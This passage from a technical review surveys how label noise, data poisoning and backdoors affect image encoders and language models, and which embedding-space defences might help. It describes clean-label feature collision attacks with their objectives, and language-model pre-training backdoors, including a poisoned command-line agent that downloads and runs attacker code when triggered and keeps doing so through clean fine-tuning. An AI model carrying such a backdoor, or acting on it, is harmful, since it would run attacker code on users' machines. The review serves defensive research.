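| 20% | 76.3% | 27.7% | 74.7% | 40.5% |
| 30% | 73.1% | 26.5% | 68.1% | 38.6% |

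The ResNet-50 CLIP model lost six points when 30% of its training captions were wrong. By contrast, Carlini and Terzis needed to poison only 0.01% of a CLIP dataset to create a backdoor that worked half the time.

Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the frozen encoders and tested them on two kinds of task. In familiar tasks, the probe's training and test images come from the same source. These tasks used 14 datasets, including images of flowers, cars and satellite photographs. In shifted tasks, the test images look different from the training images, as when a probe trained on photographs has to classify sketches.

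On familiar tasks, encoders pre-trained with 5% noise, and sometimes 10%, did better on average than those pre-trained on clean data. Accuracy fell at higher noise rates. On shifted tasks, 5% noise lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. A developer who tested an encoder only on familiar tasks might therefore conclude that the noise was harmless or even useful.

The benefit could be tiny. In object detection with one common method, average precision was 38.5 after clean pre-training, 38.6 with 5% noise and 37.9 with 30%. Fine-tuning the whole encoder also shrank the differences, which largely disappeared for ResNet-50, but Chen and colleagues still found a significant gap for ViT-B-16.

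### What noise does to the singular values

To find out how noise had changed the features, Chen and colleagues put the embeddings of each downstream dataset into a matrix *F*, with one row per image, and computed its singular values. A singular value σ measures how far the embeddings extend along one direction of the embedding space, and σ<sub>1</sub> is the largest. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is each singular value's share of their sum, the two measures that Chen and colleagues defined are:

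$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log p_1$$

Singular value entropy (SVE) is high when the values are nearly equal, so that the embeddings make use of many directions. The largest singular value ratio (LSVR) has a confusing name, because the minus sign makes it *rise* as the largest value's share falls. (One figure caption in the 2023 paper has this backwards, but the formula and the main text agree.)

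Three invented sets of singular values show how the measures behave, using natural logarithms:

| Singular values | Shares | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Pre-training noise raised both measures, roughly as if singular values of 6, 3 and 1 had become 4, 3 and 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that a slightly flatter spectrum helps on familiar tasks because the encoder captures more of the structure in the images, but that at higher noise rates the extra directions mostly store memorised errors. They link the decline on shifted tasks to the weakening of the largest singular value, whose direction they expect to transfer best.

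The evidence for this is a correlation across five noise levels, and anything else that rises with noise would show a similar correlation. SVE also kept rising after accuracy on familiar tasks began to fall, so a high value could mean either richer features or memorised noise.

If the explanation is right, it raises a concern about the spreading penalties discussed earlier, because noise already flattens the singular value spectrum and a strong penalty might flatten it further. SIGReg aims for perfectly isotropic embeddings, which have equal singular values and therefore the highest possible LSVR.

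### Repairing noisy features with NMTune

Chen and colleagues used their diagnosis to design NMTune, which leaves the pre-trained encoder frozen and trains a small network to turn its features *F* into new features *Z*. Three penalties shape *Z*:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \left\lVert \frac{F}{\lVert F\rVert_2} - \frac{Z}{\lVert Z\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2^2 \qquad L_{\text{COV}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\neq j} C(Z)_{ij}^2 \qquad L_{\text{SVD}} = -\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

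The consistency term, *L*<sub>MSE</sub>, keeps the new features close to the old ones so that the network retains what the encoder learned. *L*<sub>COV</sub> is VICReg's covariance penalty, applied to the *D* coordinates of *Z*, and is meant to raise SVE. The dominant singular value term, *L*<sub>SVD</sub>, encourages a larger share for σ<sub>1</sub>, which lowers LSVR. The last two terms can both succeed, as in the third row of the table above, where the largest value keeps its 60% share while the others even out. NMTune adds the sum of the three terms, multiplied by 0.01, to the ordinary classification loss.

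The team tested NMTune on public models whose training data probably contain noise. The accuracies or benchmark scores for five of them, with the small network alone as a control, were:

| Model | Familiar: linear probe | Familiar: network alone | Familiar: NMTune | Shifted: linear probe | Shifted: network alone | Shifted: NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 (images) | 76.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
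| Swin-L (images) | 81.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | 86.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-2 (text) | 58.7 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
| text-ada-002 (text, through an API) | 57.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 53.5 |

The penalties improved on the network alone by about half a point to two points. But nobody has a clean version of these models for comparison, so the gains could come from better tuning in general rather than from undoing noise.

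The encoders with known noise rates are more informative. With NMTune, the encoder pre-trained on clean data became the best on familiar tasks, which removed the odd advantage of the encoder pre-trained with 5% noise. The gap between those two encoders on shifted tasks also narrowed. These results fit the idea that noise and spectrum are connected, although NMTune improved the clean encoder as well. They are weaker support for a defence during pre-training, because NMTune acts only afterwards and the same penalties might behave differently while an encoder is still learning from wrong labels. When the downstream labels were noisy too, NMTune did worse than a plain linear probe once more than 40% of them were wrong.

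### Perturbing embeddings during pre-training

A team with some of the same members did change pre-training itself, in diffusion models, which generate images from random noise by removing it step by step. A class label or caption *y* steers the process through a conditioning embedding *c(y)*. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) corrupted between 2.5% and 20% of the labels or captions and pre-trained more than 50 models.

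Slight corruption, up to 7.5%, improved the images, but heavier corruption eventually made them worse. The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Late in one training run on ImageNet, FID was 10.1 with clean labels and 9.0 when 2.5% of the labels were wrong.

This led the researchers to conditional embedding perturbation (CEP), which leaves the data alone and adds a fresh random vector δ to the conditioning embedding at every training step:

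$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\ t,\ c(y)+\delta\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is an image with noise ε added, and the model ε<sub>θ</sub> has to predict that noise. In the uniform version, each of the *d* coordinates of δ lies between −γ/√*d* and γ/√*d*, with γ set to 1. For an embedding with 512 coordinates, no coordinate moves by more than 0.044, and the whole vector typically has a length of about 0.58. A second version draws δ from a Gaussian. The FID scores were:

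| Model and data | No perturbation | Uniform CEP | Gaussian CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, ImageNet | 9.44 | 7.00 | 6.91 |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 6.76 | 5.51 | 5.92 |
| Latent diffusion, CC3M | 19.85 | 17.93 | 18.59 |
| Latent consistency model, CC3M | 23.59 | 22.91 | 23.40 |

On the first of these models, Chen and colleagues also compared CEP with other ways of adding noise. All of them did better than clean training, but CEP did best. Dropout, which randomly blanks part of the embedding, gave an FID of 8.67, and label smoothing, which softens the labels, gave 8.49. Using a fixed set of wrong labels gave 8.44, and choosing new wrong labels throughout training gave 8.13.

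For a simplified model with Gaussian classes, the researchers' theory suggests why. Perturbing the labels adds the same amount of variance to the generated images in every direction, so the model is less likely to stay too close to its training examples. Their proof that this improves quality assumes that the noise shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. For ImageNet, the theory gives a noise scale of about 0.03, close to the 0.04 they used.

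CEP regularises embeddings during pre-training, and the gains are substantial. But the main results come from data without added corruption, and slight corruption had improved the models anyway, so there was no damage for CEP to prevent. CEP reportedly also helps on corrupted ImageNet labels. It probably would not stop an attacker, because the perturbations average out to zero. If hundreds of poisoned captions all point to the same false image content, the model can still learn the connection.

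### Why contrastive features resist wrong labels

In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (2022), Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman pre-trained encoders without labels and used noisy labels only to train a classifier afterwards. They proved that, if the images form compact and distinct sub-classes, the embeddings have one large singular value for each sub-class and the rest are small. The correct labels align with the directions that have large singular values.

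A regularised linear classifier multiplies the part of the labels that lies along a direction by σ²/(σ² + β), where β is the strength of its weight penalty. With β at 0.1, it keeps 91% of that part where σ is 1 but only 9% where σ is 0.1. Random label errors spread over all the directions, so the classifier discards most of the error.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels chosen at random from the wrong classes, fine-tuning a SimCLR encoder reached 72.0% accuracy. ELR, the best of the specialised noise-handling methods without contrastive pre-training, reached 69.5%, and combining the two reached 77.7%. At 20% noise the combination helped little, reaching 91.3% compared with 90.6% for ELR alone. Xue and colleagues also found that adding contrastive pre-training to ELR raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.5% on a 50-class subset of WebVision, which has real web labels.

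*Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that this kind of benefit does not depend on a particular self-supervised objective, as long as the features are learned before the classifier is trained on the wrong labels. The protection therefore probably comes from the order of training rather than from any one regulariser. Because the encoder is trained first, these results cover only noise that never reaches it. *TextTeacher* (2026) deals with labels that are wrong while the image model trains. It adds a training signal from captions, which reduces the harm from up to 50% random ImageNet labels, but only if the captions are reliable.

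### Random text

Language models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their pre-training data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pre-trained small GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by only about 1% with 20% noise.

The type of noise mattered more than the amount. When the 5% noise consisted of tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the model learned the noise more easily and had a lower loss on clean text than with uniform noise. But linear classifiers trained on its features averaged 69.8% over four tasks, compared with 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the model with 20% uniform noise. The deficit disappeared when Ru and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, so the features probably still contained the information,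 but in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use.

An extra training stage before pre-training can increase this tolerance. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences that look like noise but contain learnable patterns, generated by randomly initialised recurrent networks. After 65 million such tokens, a model with a billion parameters needed 49% less ordinary text to match the final loss it would have reached without this stage, when 15% of its training sequences were random. During noisy pre-training, corrupted tokens came to draw less on other corrupted tokens. However, the method does not constrain the embeddings, and it also helped on clean data.

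### Is resistance to noise evidence of resistance to poisoning?

An encoder that helps with noisy labels can still be easy to backdoor, as SimCLR shows. Xue and colleagues used SimCLR pre-training to reach 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four-fifths of the labels wrong. Li and colleagues backdoored SimCLR on the same dataset with a 98% success rate by poisoning 1% of the images. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the wrong labels affected only the later stage of training, while the poisoned images affected the encoder from the start.

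The theory that Xue and colleagues developed helps to explain the difference. For sub-classes of equal size, they proved that the classifier recovers every correct label as long as the share of wrong labels, α, satisfies:

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + c_{\max}} - \text{a small term}$$

Here *c*<sub>max</sub> is the largest share of any sub-class's errors that goes to a single wrong class. With ten classes and evenly scattered errors, *c*<sub>max</sub> is 1/9 and the limit is close to 90%. If all of a sub-class's errors go to the same wrong class, the limit drops to 50%. In effect, each compact sub-class gets its most common label.

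An attacker can do even more damage by concentrating the errors in one sub-class. Relabelling 60% of a sub-class that makes up 1% of the data changes only 0.6% of all labels, but it leaves most of that sub-class mislabelled. Images containing the attacker's trigger can be worse because they form their own tight cluster. If they all carry the same false label, the compactness that protects ordinary classes from scattered errors makes the attacker's label easier to learn.

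Chen and colleagues tested a case somewhat closer to an attack by confining the wrong labels to ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-100. Slight noise still helped on familiar tasks, but the benefit ended at a lower noise rate on tasks involving the affected classes. The wrong labels were still random within that group and weren't chosen to produce a particular mistake.

Noise and backdoors also distort the embedding space in different ways. Random labels flatten the spectrum of the whole dataset, whereas a backdoor compresses the embeddings of triggered images into a cluster and barely affects the rest. A penalty that strengthens the largest singular value might undo some of the flattening without affecting this cluster. If the cluster lay along the dominant direction, the penalty could reinforce the backdoor's distortion.

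Ru and colleagues explain why gibberish has little effect by assuming that clean text and noise never share a context, so a model can learn to handle one without much effect on the other. A rare trigger phrase also meets this condition, which means a model can learn a backdoor while its loss on clean text looks normal.

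## Can pre-training protect a model from data poisoned later?

Many developers download a pre-trained encoder and train only a small classifier on top of it, using labelled data they collected themselves. An attacker can then poison the labelled data without touching the encoder. The encoder's arrangement of embeddings still matters, because some attacks only work if the encoder places an altered image next to an image of another class. Pre-training can make those attacks harder, and it can stop many backdoors that rely on false labels. But some simple backdoors still succeed about 90% of the time, even when the encoder is clean.

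### Attacks that use the encoder's geometry

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of an aeroplane, *t*, as a frog. In a feature collision attack, introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), the attacker takes a photograph of a frog, *b*, and makes small changes to it until the encoder *f* places it next to the aeroplane. The poisoned image is the *x* that minimises:

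$$\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the embedding towards the aeroplane, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original frog. Anyone who labels the result will correctly call it a frog, so researchers call this a clean-label attack. The classifier learns to label this part of the embedding space "frog", including the aeroplane's embedding. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that the attack works if the distance between the two embeddings is smaller than the poison's margin, which is its distance from the classifier's boundary.

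A defender could keep the poison outside the margin by making the encoder smoother or by moving the classes further apart. In an invented example, the frog and the aeroplane start 10 units apart, the margin is 2, and small changes to an image can move its embedding by up to 9 units. The poison can then get within 1 unit of the aeroplane, which is inside the margin. If the encoder were smoother, so that the same changes moved the embedding by at most 5 units, the poison could get no closer than 5 units. Starting the classes 14 units apart, with the original 9-unit limit, would also keep the poison at least 5 units away.

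The attacker also needs to know the encoder, which is easier when it is a popular public one, because two images that collide in one embedding space may be far apart in another. Freezing the encoder also helps the attacker because it preserves the geometry the attack was designed for. When *Poison Frogs!* retrained the whole network with a single poisoned image, the early layers changed and the poisoned image moved back among the frogs, away from the aeroplane it was meant to match, which stayed among the other aeroplanes.

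### Smoother features and wider gaps

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a robust foundation model against clean-label data poisoning attacks*, try to change both distances during pre-training. They reduce the distance that adversarial changes to an image can move its features, and increase the distance between the features of different classes. They had proposed the same strategy in a 2022 workshop paper, *Pre-training Robust Feature Extractor Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. A generic objective with these two aims, though not necessarily their exact formula, is:

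$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert\right] - \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\right]$$

Here δ is the worst change of size ε or less that an attacker could make to *x*, and *x*′ is an image from a different class. The scale of the embeddings has to stay fixed, or the penalties can improve without any gain in security. For example, halving every embedding would halve the effect of δ, but also the gaps between classes and the margins.

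Zhou and colleagues report that their pre-training significantly reduces the success of several leading clean-label attacks on classifiers trained later. The smoothness term should carry over to new tasks fairly well, because it doesn't depend on what the classes are. The wider gaps between classes are less certain to carry over. An encoder that learned to separate frogs from aeroplanes may still place two species of mushroom close together. The gaps would then give little benefit to a user training a mushroom classifier.

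*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) explains in more detail how smoothness can defeat a collision. Its defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to mislead the model. This takes place while the model learns from the poisoned data rather than beforehand. The researchers retrained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 500 images from an improved collision attack. The defended model classified the poisoned images by their features rather than their labels. In the frog example, it would treat the altered frogs as mislabelled aeroplanes and still classify the real aeroplane correctly.

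#### What smoothness costs

Smoothness has a price, which Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied for a related penalty:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[L(x)\right] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* measures how much the loss changes when the input changes slightly, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The theory covers kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and behaves like a very wide neural network. In this model, *m* nearly identical poisoned examples with label *y* shift the prediction for a triggered input by about:

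$$\Delta = \frac{k_0\,y\,m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the ordinary weight penalty, *k*<sub>0</sub> is the similarity between the poison and the triggered input, and *k*<sub>ζ</sub> is the poison's similarity to itself. If both similarities and the label equal 1 and *n*λ is 100, then 100 poisoned examples shift the prediction by 0.5. Raising *n*λ to 1,000 cuts the shift to 0.09, so even ordinary regularisation weakens the poison.

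Granziol proved that adding the gradient penalty always worsens the fit to the training data. A worse fit isn't necessarily bad when some of the data are poisoned, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty always reduced clean accuracy as well as attack success. Random crops and flips did little to stop the backdoor by themselves, but the attacker needed much more poison when they were combined with the penalty.

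One part of the theory seems backwards. For a common kernel, the penalty acts like an increase in the distance over which training examples influence one another. Granziol writes that this makes it harder for a poison to count as close to its trigger, but a longer distance should make it easier. The experiments don't depend on this argument, but they train networks from scratch on poisoned data and apply the penalty to the loss rather than the embeddings, so they are only indirect evidence about what drawbacks smooth pre-training would have.

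### Pre-training without the false labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, take a different approach, for developers who have one untrusted labelled dataset and enough computing power to train an encoder on it. The poisoned images are present during pre-training, but their labels are not. The defence has three stages:

1. Remove all the labels and pre-train an encoder with SimCLR.
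2. Freeze the encoder and train a classifier on all the images with their labels. Keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, and discard the rest.
3. Fine-tune the whole network on both halves, using the second half as unlabelled data.

Suppose an attacker adds a small square to photographs of cats and labels them "plane". In ordinary supervised training, the network can fit those labels by learning to detect the square, and the poisoned images form a separate cluster. During pre-training without labels, nothing connects the square with planes, and Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images stayed close to others of their true class. In the second stage, they therefore look like mislabelled cats and tend to have high loss, so the defence removes most of the false labels before fine-tuning.

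Huang and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the data for the label-consistent attack and 5% for the others. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Backdoor | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 1.0% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 98.3% | 1.7% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
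| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 98.6% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent | 99.2% | 0.3% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 90.5% | 0.3% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 95.6% | 0.2% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 96.2% | 0.3% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

The defence still prevented backdoors when the team raised the poison rate to 20%.

Pre-training without labels was essential. When Huang and colleagues pre-trained the encoder with labels and kept the other stages, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. With a frozen, label-free encoder and an ordinary classifier, they succeeded 5% to 12% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 82%. Some of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, since a classifier that gets 18% of images wrong, with its errors spread evenly over nine other classes, would put about 2% of all images in the attacker's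 class without any backdoor. The later stages removed most of the remaining attack success and restored about ten points of accuracy.

#### Poison that doesn't need false labels

Removing labels can't help if the images alone are enough to teach the encoder the backdoor. They were enough when Li and colleagues used CTRL against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the same pre-training method and dataset that Huang and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues excluded attacks of this kind, saying the attacker would need to control part of the training process, such as the loss. But CTRL and the attack of Saha and colleagues require only poisoned images.

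The defence stopped the label-consistent attack, which also uses correct labels. This is probably because random crops and colour changes can disrupt the attack's trigger, a two-by-two-pixel square, much more easily than CTRL's pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack with a trigger covering the whole image. They optimised the trigger on their own encoder so that triggered images would form a separate cluster, but the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. They suggest that the trigger failed because the defender's encoder started from different random weights. BLTO, whose trigger doesn't depend on one particular encoder, would be a more demanding test of the defence.

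### Backdoors on top of a clean encoder

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who are not the OTCCLIP team, tested the more common case, in which the user downloads an encoder and lacks the resources to retrain it. They trained a three-layer classifier with poisoned CIFAR-10 data on top of a clean ResNet-18 encoder, which had been pre-trained on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs. With 1,250 poisoned images, the BadNets attack succeeded 92% of the time and the Blended attack 89%.

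These rates are far above the 5% to 12% that Huang and colleagues measured with a frozen encoder, even though they used twice as many poisoned images. The experiments differ in several ways, including the pre-training data, so the cause is unclear. The classifier may contribute, because a three-layer network has more ways than a single linear layer to use any faint trace of the trigger left in the embedding.

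The type of trigger also matters. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained traffic sign classifiers on an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10. BadNets succeeded 95% of the time, but WaNet only 9%. The encoder apparently discarded most of the information about WaNet's slight warping of the image. Pre-training an encoder to discard more such information might block more triggers, but it could also remove details that a user needs, such as the small markings that distinguish road signs.

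Freezing the encoder also made the poisoned images harder to find. They formed a visibly separate group when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, but were mixed together with the clean images when the researchers trained only the classifier.

### Poison that lowers overall accuracy

Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), measured how much an attacker can lower a classifier's overall accuracy when the encoder is clean and frozen. Their attacker is powerful, with access to the training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure. Their main attack works as follows:

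1. Find parameters ω̂ that make the linear classifier perform badly.
2. Find a set of poisoned embeddings ζ that will make training settle on those parameters.
3. Find images that look normal but have embeddings close to ζ.

Training settles when the gradient of the loss is zero, so the second step looks for embeddings that cancel the gradient from the clean data:

$$\nabla_\omega L\big(f(\text{clean images});\hat\omega\big) + \nabla_\omega L(\zeta;\hat\omega) = 0$$

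The third step, called feature matching, resembles a feature collision, except that the attacker aims for a chosen point in the embedding space instead of another image's embedding. Lu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with two encoders. One was a ResNet-18 pre-trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 itself, with a clean accuracy of 89.7%. The other was a larger ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 93.0%. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the attacker adds 1,500 images (3% of the training set) or 50,000 images (as many as the clean data):

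| Attack | CIFAR-10 encoder, 3% | ImageNet encoder, 3% | CIFAR-10 encoder, 100% | ImageNet encoder, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images optimised directly, no limits | 29.5 | 39.4 | 36.6 | 43.6 |
| Images optimised directly, kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 | 14.4 | 17.0 |
| Feature matching, stricter limit on changes | 6.3 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| Feature matching, looser limit on changes | 12.4 | 33.5 | 24.6 | 43.4 |

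The unlimited attack produces meaningless images, with pixel values up to 100 times the normal size, so a basic check on the data would remove them. Limits on the attack make a large difference because poisoned embeddings are hard to turn back into normal-looking images. When Lu and colleagues inserted the poisoned embeddings directly at the 3% budget, accuracy fell by 37 points with the CIFAR-10 encoder and 43 points with the ImageNet encoder. A smoother encoder should make the conversion to images even harder, because small changes to an image would move its embedding less. Lu and colleagues used standard encoders, so their results don't test this.

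The ImageNet encoder appeared much more vulnerable than the CIFAR-10 one mostly because about a tenth of its feature-matching images had abnormally large pixel values. When Lu and colleagues removed these images, the loss under the stricter limit fell from 21.5 points to 7.2, close to the 6.3 points for the CIFAR-10 encoder. A simple range check on the later data thus prevented two-thirds of the damage without any change to pre-training.

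Better encoders may still offer some protection. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that deeper encoders trained for longer made a classifier for trucks and ships more resistant to this kind of poisoning. The pattern held when the researchers excluded trucks and ships from pre-training. However, an encoder that has never seen a user's classes may make more errors on clean data, and the researchers caution that a fair comparison must count both those errors and the ones the poison adds.

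## Do these defences work for language models?

Nobody seems to have tested these defences on language models, although the attacks are well documented. AATMF recommends embedding space regularisation for this setting, but the defences with good experimental results protect image encoders and image–text models. Researchers have built regularisers for token embeddings, but they did so to improve generated text or keep training stable, and there are several reasons to doubt that these regularisers would stop a backdoor.

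### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies of pre-training attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. The researchers pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the main comparison, each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

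In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn it.

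Penalties computed on one batch at a time already work poorly against rare poison in images, and language models would be an even harder case. If a batch holds two million tokens, the 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would appear in only about one batch in 520.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested no other defence and did not check whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

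Searching the training data for a planted behaviour can fail to reveal it, as *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed. The paper's models, with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, learned to link a secret prompt with a secret response although neither appeared in the training data. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The test was fairly lenient, since it required only that the right tokens be among the model's top predictions, but for the largest model the odds of a chance match were below 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

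Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, so they made little effort to hide the poison. An off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality. They left the effect of later training to future work.

### Backdoors in models that act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole training of an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's code. The researchers pre-trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained them on human preferences, and used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

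The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other is ordinary text that may already be on the victim's machine, such as a file path with a particular company's name in it. The table gives attack success rates after all the clean training, using the more effective of two kinds of poison:

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
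|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% could therefore correspond to an average of only about 8% per attempt, though the true average may be much higher. Even 8% would be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

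Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With ordinary text as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used for requests. A developer who tested the model straight after pre-training could easily have concluded that it was safe.

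Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. The success rate fell to 0.8% when 0.01% of the data was poisoned and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. One run with 0.1% poison ended at 20.0%, about twice the average for that setting. These results suggest that using much less poison makes the backdoor much weaker, but not always harmless.

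They discuss screening the data and checking an agent's commands before it runs them, but test neither. The more effective poison reads like ordinary technical prose, so a quality classifier like the one that caught the poison in *Winter Soldier* would probably miss more of it.

### Regularisers for token embeddings

A language model computes a vector *h*, the hidden state, from the text so far. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of *h* and that token's vector *w*, then turns the scores into probabilities. Many models use the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, which is called weight tying.

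Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, noticed that the vectors in such tables tend to crowd into a narrow cone. Training pulls the vector of the correct next token towards the hidden state and pushes all the other vectors away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so it mostly gets pushed, and other rare tokens get pushed in much the same direction. To widen the cone, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine similarity between vectors to the loss:

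$$R_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j = \lVert m\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is token *i*'s vector scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average of these scaled vectors. The second form follows from the first by simple algebra and shows that the penalty depends only on how far the average is from zero, not on how the vectors are arranged around it. The method improved machine translation by about one point on BLEU, a standard translation score, and improved the prediction of ordinary text.

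*Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) criticises this penalty for separating all pairs of tokens, including those with similar meanings. It also proves that rare tokens can still drift into the cone. It proposes Laplacian regularisation instead, which penalises the squared distance between two tokens' vectors in proportion to how similar the tokens' contexts are. "Cat" and "dog" should therefore stay close, while "cat" and "parliament" are free to separate.

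The gains were small. On a standard collection of news text, one model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, was 57.3 without a regulariser, 57.2 with the cosine penalty and 56.4 with the Laplacian one. Zhang and colleagues report that installing a newer version of their software lowered another model's perplexity by 1.2, more than either penalty did here.

In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) guide the singular values of the output embedding table during training so that they decline slowly from largest to smallest. This keeps the vectors from depending on just a few directions.

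Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, changed the training updates rather than the loss. They had found that freezing the vectors of rare tokens made the whole embedding table more isotropic, so rare tokens seemed to be making the vectors of common tokens less isotropic too. Their method weakens the updates that push a rare token's vector away from contexts where other tokens are correct. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, and overall perplexity did not change.

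In January 2026, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, tackled a different problem. Late in pre-training, a model's scores can grow so large that rounding errors ruin the run. The researchers trace this to a shift of all the output vectors away from the origin, and they offer two remedies, one that subtracts the average vector μ after every training step and one that penalises it:

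$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \mu \qquad\qquad R_\mu = \lambda\,\mu\cdot\mu, \quad \text{where } \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i$$

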